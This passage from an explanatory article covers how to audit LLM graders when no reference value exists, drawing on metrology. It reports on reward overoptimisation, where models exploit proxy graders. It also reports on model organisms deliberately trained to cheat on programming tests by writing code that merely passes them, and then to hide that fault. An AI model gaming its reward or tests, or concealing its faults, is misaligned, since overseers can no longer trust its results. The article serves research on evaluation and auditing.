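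If the grader is accurate, Y is better. If it is too harsh on a quarter of the middling answers, X is better, because X has more middling answers. The grader treats both systems alike in either case, and you can't tell from its scores which case is real.

The problem arises because the harsh grader doesn't fit the straight-line model. It gives average scores of 1, 1.75 and 3 to answers that deserve 1, 2 and 3, and those points don't lie on a line. If they did, each system's average score would be a + b × its true average, and the systems would stay in the correct order for any positive gain b. A pass/fail grader can't have this fault because answers have only two true values, and two points always lie on a line.

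Vossler and colleagues prove that adding graders doesn't solve the problem in general. Their proof concerns how often each grader gives each score to each system. Older methods for combining several people's labels also compare the scores that different graders gave to the same answer, and can recover error rates. But they usually assume that the graders' errors are independent, and the studies of grader panels contradict that assumption.

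The theorem rules out ranking only some pairs of systems. If one system gets mostly 1s and another mostly 3s, almost any plausible grader would put them in the same order. Vossler and colleagues therefore developed a statistical method that varies the assumptions about the graders and checks whether the ranking changes. They tried it on five benchmarks. For the three with objective or reference answers, they chose Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini as graders because these models make mistakes.

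Rankings on three of the benchmarks hardly changed when the researchers stopped assuming constant error rates, with correlations above 0.95 between the old and new orders. The correlation was 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems scored on three levels, and 0.77 on MMLU-Pro. Answers on MMLU-Pro are either right or wrong, but the ranking could still change because the two-level theorem depends on constant error rates and the systems' results were close together.

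The next table compares the method's rankings with the true ones. The last two columns show how often a system's true rank fell inside its 95% interval, for the new method and for an ordinary bootstrap, which accounts only for sampling error.

| Benchmark | Levels | Correlation with true ranking | Inside the new interval | Inside the bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 2 | 0.92 | 89% | 56% |
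| MMLU-Pro | 2 | 0.94 | 100% | 47% |
| Omni-MATH | 3 | 0.79 | 74% | 37% |
| SummEval | 5 | 0.89 | 92% | 73% |
| MT-Bench | 5 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

The main improvement is in the intervals. Simply averaging the graders' scores gave similar correlations, from 0.77 to 0.94. For Omni-MATH, the "true" ranking came from the same two graders after they had seen reference solutions, so it may contain some of their errors.

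Using a few true scores can work about as well. With true scores for 5% of the questions, prediction-powered inference produced intervals that contained the true rank for 89% of systems on GPQA, 95% on MMLU-Pro and 89% on Omni-MATH. But its ranking on GPQA was less accurate, with a correlation of 0.77.

Without labels, the results depend heavily on what the researchers assume about the graders. When Vossler and colleagues replaced their usual assumptions with a looser set, the ranking on MMLU-Pro was almost reversed, with a correlation of −0.89. The fitted model estimated that the graders passed 84% of wrong answers and only 63% of correct ones. That explanation fitted the scores as well as the right one, and the usual assumptions avoid it only by ruling out such graders from the start.

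## Grader errors for which no reference value exists

An auditor's options for dealing with a missing reference value depend on why it is missing. A chemist without a pure sample of a substance may be able to make one, but nobody can make a sample of a substance that has no agreed definition. The table lists five reasons why a grader's scores may have no reference value to be checked against, and more than one can apply to the same grader.

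| Why there is no reference value | Example | Best available substitute |
|---|---|---|
| People have not agreed what the score means | Helpfulness, style | A fuller definition, or a record of every rating that people find reasonable |
| Nobody available can check the work | A proof too hard for the markers | A worked solution, a machine-checked proof or a later outcome |
| The people who set the reference make the same error as the grader | Persuasive wrong answers | A check that persuasive writing can't affect |
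| Somebody has optimised the answers against the grader | Legal answers stuffed with citations | Fresh human marks on the highest-scoring answers |
| The failure is rare or has few confirmed examples | Deception | Models deliberately trained to have the fault |

### Qualities without an agreed definition

A reference value can't be more precise than the definition of the quantity being measured. JCGM calls this limit *definitional uncertainty*, the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from the finite detail in a definition. It is the smallest uncertainty achievable in practice when measuring that quantity. Defining the diameter of the bored hole described earlier as that of the largest cylinder that fits would remove most of its definitional uncertainty.

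Suppose a rubric for helpfulness doesn't cover unrequested background information. An answer with a lot of background might deserve 8 out of 10 on one reading of the rubric and 6 on another. If half of the markers adopt each reading, their average will approach 7 as more of them mark the answer, but that 7 depends on the mix of markers and matches neither reading. A grader that gives the answer 8 is exactly right on the first reading and 2 points too generous on the second.

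In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to audits when a rater could consider more than one rating reasonable, which they call "rating indeterminacy". Most rating tasks still force the rater to pick one. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which includes every option the rater finds reasonable.

In an invented example, many people and two graders judge whether a comment is toxic. Running each grader many times gives its percentage.

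| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Choose "toxic" when forced | Find "toxic" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Grader A | 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Grader B | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

People who find both options reasonable choose "not toxic" when forced, while grader A chooses "toxic". An ordinary audit would therefore show that grader B matches people perfectly and that grader A is 30 percentage points too high. But suppose a website blocks any comment that at least half of its readers could reasonably call toxic. The website would block this comment if it used people's response sets or grader A's, but not if it used grader B's. It would also let the comment through if it used grader A's and subtracted the apparent offset.

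Forced choices can't separate these cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many patterns of reasonable ratings can produce the same forced choices. Collecting more ratings of the same kind averages out lapses of attention but doesn't show how people choose when two options seem equally reasonable.

The researchers tested nine commercial models, all now old, on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary was fluent or consistent with its source. They put each question to the models both as a forced choice and with response sets, which let a model select every option it found acceptable. They then estimated how often a model that had chosen the negative option would also accept the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, this ranged from 10% to 53% depending on the model, so graders differ in how they settle cases where they find both options acceptable. Selecting the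 grader that best matched people's forced choices led to results up to 31% worse than selecting one with response sets. For fluency, selecting by one standard measure of agreement favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that choice added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

However, Guerdan and colleagues had only forced choices from people, so they had to assume how often people who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. They tried values across the range they had found in the models. The experiment therefore shows how misleading an ordinary audit can be, but it doesn't establish how misleading audits typically are.

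They recommend first trying to remove the indeterminacy by adding a clearly defined option such as "maybe", and collecting response sets if that isn't possible. In their experiments, asking for both kinds of rating on just 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. The method applies only to ratings with a few fixed options, so it wouldn't help with a score from 1 to 100.

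### Work that nobody available can check

Sometimes the definition is clear but the work is too hard for the grader to mark. *Graders Should Cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the grader information that the model under test doesn't see, such as a worked solution, marking guidelines for the particular question, or a description of an image. The grader then compares an answer with a solution, which is easier than solving the problem.

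One test of giving graders worked solutions used 148 olympiad-level problems from the MathOdyssey benchmark. Human experts compared 136 pairs of solutions, and several models then compared the same pairs. The correlation between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts and the experts' was 0.71 with the worked solutions and 0.34 without them. A simple program that checked only whether the final answers were right reached 0.60, so knowing the final answer probably accounts for much of the improvement.

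The method also raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on RewardBench from 88.1% to 94.4%. That result is harder to interpret because a model wrote some of the guidelines after reading rated responses, apparently from the same benchmark. The researchers also report that graders with the extra information outperformed individual human raters on Vibe-Eval, a set of questions about images. But at one point they describe guidelines that a model wrote from all the human ratings for each question. If the test used those guidelines, the grader had a summary of the ratings it was supposed to predict.

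Giving a grader extra information, such as a worked solution, doesn't necessarily remove its biases. Zhou and colleagues found that a preference for its own answers could explain 43.3% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's grading errors on Vibe-Eval without the extra information and 45.5% with it. They conclude that the information had no effect on self-preference. But the smallest totals that fit these percentages are 30 errors without the information and 11 with it. If those are the actual totals, the number of errors that self-preference could explain fell from 13 to 5, and 11 errors are too few to tell whether the share changed.

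Very hard problems leave an auditor without span references, because nearly every answer to them is wrong. Zhou and colleagues gave the models under test hints made from worked solutions, which raised accuracy on a set of difficult competition problems from almost zero to about 80%. An auditor could obtain correct answers in the same way, but would need to check that the grader scores them as it would unaided ones.

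The checks above require a problem that somebody has already solved. If nobody has, a machine-checked proof can sometimes serve as the reference. Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so the result is reliable even if no person could follow the argument. However, somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question. The check also covers only the formal proof, while a grader usually marks an argument in ordinary language, and people often write faulty proofs of true theorems. A reference value of zero is easier to establish, because if a proof assistant confirms that a statement is false, every written proof of it must be wrong.

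Later outcomes can provide references for forecasts, designs and research proposals. These outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion of the work, but they may arrive after the developer has replaced the grader, or be available only for work that the grader passed. Suppose a grader passes 80 of 200 research proposals, a laboratory carries out only those, and 60 succeed. Three-quarters of the passed proposals were good, but the grader's sensitivity is still unknown. It is 100% if none of the 120 rejected proposals would have succeeded and 50% if 60 of them would have. To estimate it, the laboratory would have to carry out a random sample of the rejected proposals.

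Luck also affects whether a proposal succeeds, so a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the grader's score was right. Like errors in human marks, luck makes the grader's gain look smaller than it is.

### Errors that people share with the grader

Human scores are the usual reference for persuasive writing, but such writing can mislead people as well as the grader. Comparing the grader's scores with human scores, like comparing two graders, reveals only the difference between their errors. If a wrong but persuasive answer deserves 4 points out of 10, but human markers give it 6 and the grader gives it 6.5, an audit would record the grader's error as 0.5 points instead of 2.5.

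A better grader would do worse in the audit. If it ignored the persuasive writing and gave the answer 4 points, it would appear to be 2 points too harsh.

Close agreement among human markers doesn't rule out an error they all share. If persuasive writing shifts every marker's score by 2 points, the markers will still agree with one another.

There is some evidence that people's unaided ratings contain avoidable mistakes. On Vibe-Eval, Zhou and colleagues found that an individual's ratings came closer to the average vote of five people when that person also had the extra information. But the comparison treated that average as the truth, so it couldn't detect a mistake that all five people made.

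To measure an error that people and the grader share, an auditor needs answers whose correctness can be checked without relying on anyone's judgment. Programs work well because they can be run and tested. The auditor could take 200 programs that fail their tests, write a plain explanation and a persuasive one for each, and ask both people and the grader which programs are correct. Suppose people pass 20% of the programs with plain explanations and 35% of those with persuasive ones, and the grader does the same. Comparing the grader's pass rates with people's would reveal no error. But every program failed its tests, so every pass is wrong, and persuasive writing raised both false-pass rates by 15 points.

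This works only where such a check exists. An auditor who finds the effect in programming has reason to suspect it in essays about history, but can't use the 15 points to correct the grader's scores on those essays.

### Answers optimised against the grader

A grader with an offset of 0 and a gain of 1 will still overrate answers selected for their high scores, and calibration on ordinary answers will not reveal this. Suppose the true values and the grader's random errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. A developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that score will be about 3.5 points above the mean, but the answer's true value will be only about 1.8 points above it, with the grader's error making up the difference.

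Training a model on a grader's scores also favours whatever the grader overrates, and it can produce kinds of answer that were very rare before. An auditor can't prepare reference items for these answers, because nobody knows what they will look like until training produces them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the term *reward overoptimisation* for one possible result, in which the grader's scores keep rising while the quality of the answers stops improving and eventually falls.

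Measuring a grader's errors requires the true value of every answer, including the strange ones that appear late in training. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues supplied these values by having a reward model define the truth. This "gold" model chose the better answer in many pairs, and a second reward model, the proxy, learned from those choices. The researchers then optimised answers against the proxy and scored them with both models. The gap between the two scores, which measures how far the answers exploit the proxy's errors, grew with the amount of optimisation along a predictable curve. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces the graph of this main result.

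Researchers still use the design, as in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), where the gold model has 70 billion parameters and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each prompt, so the training sets covered between two and a thousand prompts. The square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons fitted the results well across proxy sizes, levels of label noise, and ways of optimising. This quantity increases by only about 40% from 600 comparisons to 300,000, so collecting more labels of the same kind soon brings small returns.

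Where on the scale a proxy makes its errors also matters. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares a proxy that reverses the order of the best answers with one that reverses the order of the worst. When the first proxy reverses the top 10%, the best answer scores lower than one that barely makes the top tenth. Performance with that proxy can look acceptable after a little training, but it collapses as the model moves further from its starting point. A proxy that can tell good answers from the best ones is enough to guide training well. Testing a grader on obviously bad answers therefore shows little about whether it is safe to train on. Checking that requires reference items near the top of the scale, which are the hardest to obtain.

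*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall with graders that follow a rubric. In a run on medical questions, the proxy and gold scores rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the gap between them had widened from 29 to 44 points, so the final gold score was about 28%. In a run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

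In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model for legal reasoning with a proxy that deliberately rewarded surface features, such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. In the straight-line model, the proxy's offset increased by about 2.2 points in a single training run, so a calibration from the start of the run would have been useless by the end. This proxy was easy to exploit, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to graders that try to judge the substance of an answer.

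Researchers treat the gold score as the truth, so within an experiment it has no error by definition, but it is not the true quality of an answer. If the gold model and the proxy both favour long answers, optimisation will raise both scores and the researchers will record an improvement. A falling gold score suggests that something has gone wrong, but a rising one could reflect either better answers or a fault that the two models share.

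Outside the laboratory, the best substitute for a reference value is to keep collecting human marks during training, especially on the answers the grader scores highest. A second grader not used in training can also help detect when the first is overrating answers. But if the developer uses the second grader's scores to decide when to stop training or which version to keep, those scores become part of the selection, and the second grader will also begin to overrate the result.

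### Rare failures and deliberately trained faults

Some graders look for failures that almost never occur. If a model deceives its user in 1 of every 10,000 answers, a random sample of 200 answers has a 2% chance of containing at least one deceptive answer. Collecting 30 deceptive answers would take a sample of about 300,000 on average, and someone would have to recognise which ones were deceptive.

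An auditor can still measure how often the grader raises false alarms on ordinary answers, since nearly all of them are honest. Even a 1% false alarm rate matters, because in a million answers with only 100 deceptive ones, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms. But nobody can use ordinary answers to check what share of the deceptive ones the grader catches.

Researchers therefore train models to have a known fault, and call them *model organisms*, after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. *AuditBench* (2026) provides a collection of such models with hidden behaviours for testing auditing tools. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes how to make them. In the first stage, a model learns one of 16 odd behaviours from transcripts or from documents that another model has written. One behaviour is cheating on hard or impossible programming problems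 by writing code that only produces the results needed to pass the tests. In the second stage, the model learns to conceal its odd behaviour.

The second stage is necessary because a model that admits its fault when asked is too easy to catch and a poor imitation of a model that hides it. Even so, in an earlier exercise that *AuditBench* describes, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting its reward. With only four teams, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

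An auditor knows which fault each of these models has because somebody put it there. But the fault won't appear in every answer, so people still have to confirm which answers show it before using them as reference items. The auditor can then measure how often a grader catches that fault in that model.

It is much less clear that the result applies to faults that arise by accident. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that training on a narrow task leaves traces in a model's internal activity that help auditing tools work out what the training was for. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave no such trace. This difference matters most for tools that look inside a model, but narrow training could also make the model's answers unusual in ways that help a grader. The paper also cites a finding that research results from these models depend strongly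 and unpredictably on how the models were trained.

Medical laboratories would settle the question by testing for commutability, which means comparing the manufactured samples with real ones. For deception, there may be too few confirmed real examples for this comparison. The next best option is to vary the fault, the training recipe and the amount of concealment. If a grader catches between 85% and 90% of the deceptive answers in every version, it might do as well on natural ones. If the rate ranges from 20% to 95%, an average would be meaningless.

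*How to train your model organism* proposes checking whether a trained model's internal activity looks natural, and training for several such goals at once. These steps could rule out some poor imitations, but they can't show that a model has the fault in the form it would take if it arose by accident.

### How metrologists manage without a true value

Metrologists can't know true values either, and they have several ways of working without them. One is to agree on a conventional value. JCGM gives the standard acceleration of free fall, 9.80665 metres per second squared, as an example. The actual acceleration varies from place to place, but engineers who use the agreed figure can compare their calculations. An agreed value may have an uncertainty of zero because it is chosen rather than estimated.

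A panel could do the same for helpfulness by discussing 100 answers and publishing a binding score for each. A grader's offset and gain relative to those scores would then be well defined, and two companies could compare their graders on the same basis. The calibration would certify that a grader follows the panel's decisions, but not that users find the high-scoring answers helpful. Publishing the answers would let developers train on them, so the panel would need to keep some private.

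The second approach is to use a *reference measurement procedure*, JCGM's term for a procedure that metrologists trust enough to judge other procedures by. The German hormone study described earlier used one to find the true values for fresh serum. Such procedures are often too slow or expensive for everyday use. The equivalent for a grader might be to have experts look up every factual claim in an answer, with written rules about which sources count. This could measure a grader's errors in judging factual accuracy, as far as the experts' sources are right, but it would not show whether the answer was clear or useful.

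Metrologists also compare laboratories by sending the same sample to all of them, as China's national centre does with troponin. To apply this to marking, several organisations would each train their own markers on the same written rubric and mark the same answers without conferring. If the average marks from five organisations were 61, 63, 62, 60 and 74, the last organisation probably read the rubric differently. If all five averages fell between 60 and 63, the rubric would evidently be clear enough for independent groups to apply in the same way, and the reference value would be reproducible. It could still be wrong, since markers everywhere may overrate persuasive writing.

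These methods are most useful when the definition is vague or the work is hard to check. They help less with answers optimised against a grader, because someone has to repeat the work on new answers as training continues. None of them can supply natural examples of a failure that nobody has seen.

### The case for establishing validity first

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, doubt that checking scores against labels is enough. They argue that evaluating generative AI is the kind of measurement problem social scientists have faced for more than fifty years. Like ideology and democracy, helpfulness and mathematical reasoning are abstract, and people disagree about what they mean. In their view, researchers must first gather evidence of *validity*, meaning that the scores measure the intended concept and are useful for the intended purpose.

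They recommend defining the broad concept explicitly before building any instrument. For example, to measure how much of a system's output demeans social groups, researchers would choose the groups and list the relevant patterns of language, such as comparing people to animals. They would then decide how to combine the counts, and only then write instructions for human or automated markers. Keeping the steps separate lets people who know nothing about machine learning object to the definition. Members of the groups might point out that the list omits slurs, or calling disabled people "inspirational". They would have a much harder time finding these omissions in a grader's prompt and code.

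Wallach and colleagues then list seven kinds of evidence. Scores should resemble those from other validated measures of the same concept and differ from scores for other concepts, so a measure of demeaning text shouldn't simply detect hostility. The scores should help predict related events and fit what people already know about the concept. Researchers should also consider how the measurement will affect people. If a company uses the scores to suppress demeaning text, it may also suppress useful advice for disabled people who want to write about their lives.

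The best argument for this approach is that calibration takes its reference values for granted. Wallach and colleagues discuss two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, whose designers gave crowdworkers only a general definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. A grader could match their labels perfectly, with an offset of 0 and a gain of 1, and nobody would know exactly what it was measuring. Even a correct answer key doesn't remove the problem. Some models' scores on mathematical benchmarks correlate with how often particular numbers appear in their training data. A grader could judge every answer correctly, and the total score would still partly measure familiarity with those numbers rather than skill at reasoning.

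Known-value checks can show that a grader is wrong before anyone has settled the definition of quality. Under any sensible definition, a grader should not give 90% to a proof of a false statement or reward a blank answer. The checks also give an error rate with a confidence interval, and sometimes a correction. Evidence of validity is often much less specific. Much of it consists of correlations, which stay the same however harsh a grader is. Comparing a grader with another measure also requires someone to have validated that measure first. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive answer to how much evidence of validity is enough.

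Metrologists also have to define a quantity before measuring it, and a vague definition adds definitional uncertainty. The disagreement is about what to do first, and the answer depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. An auditor doesn't need a theory of mathematical reasoning to measure how often a grader passes wrong answers to multiplication problems. But someone who wants to conclude that a model reasons well does need such a theory, even if the grader is accurate.

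Helpfulness has to be defined before an auditor can measure the grader's error on even a single answer. Until somebody decides whether unrequested background counts, the answer in the earlier example could deserve 6 or 8, so an auditor who reported the grader's offset to a tenth of a point would claim more precision than the rubric allows.
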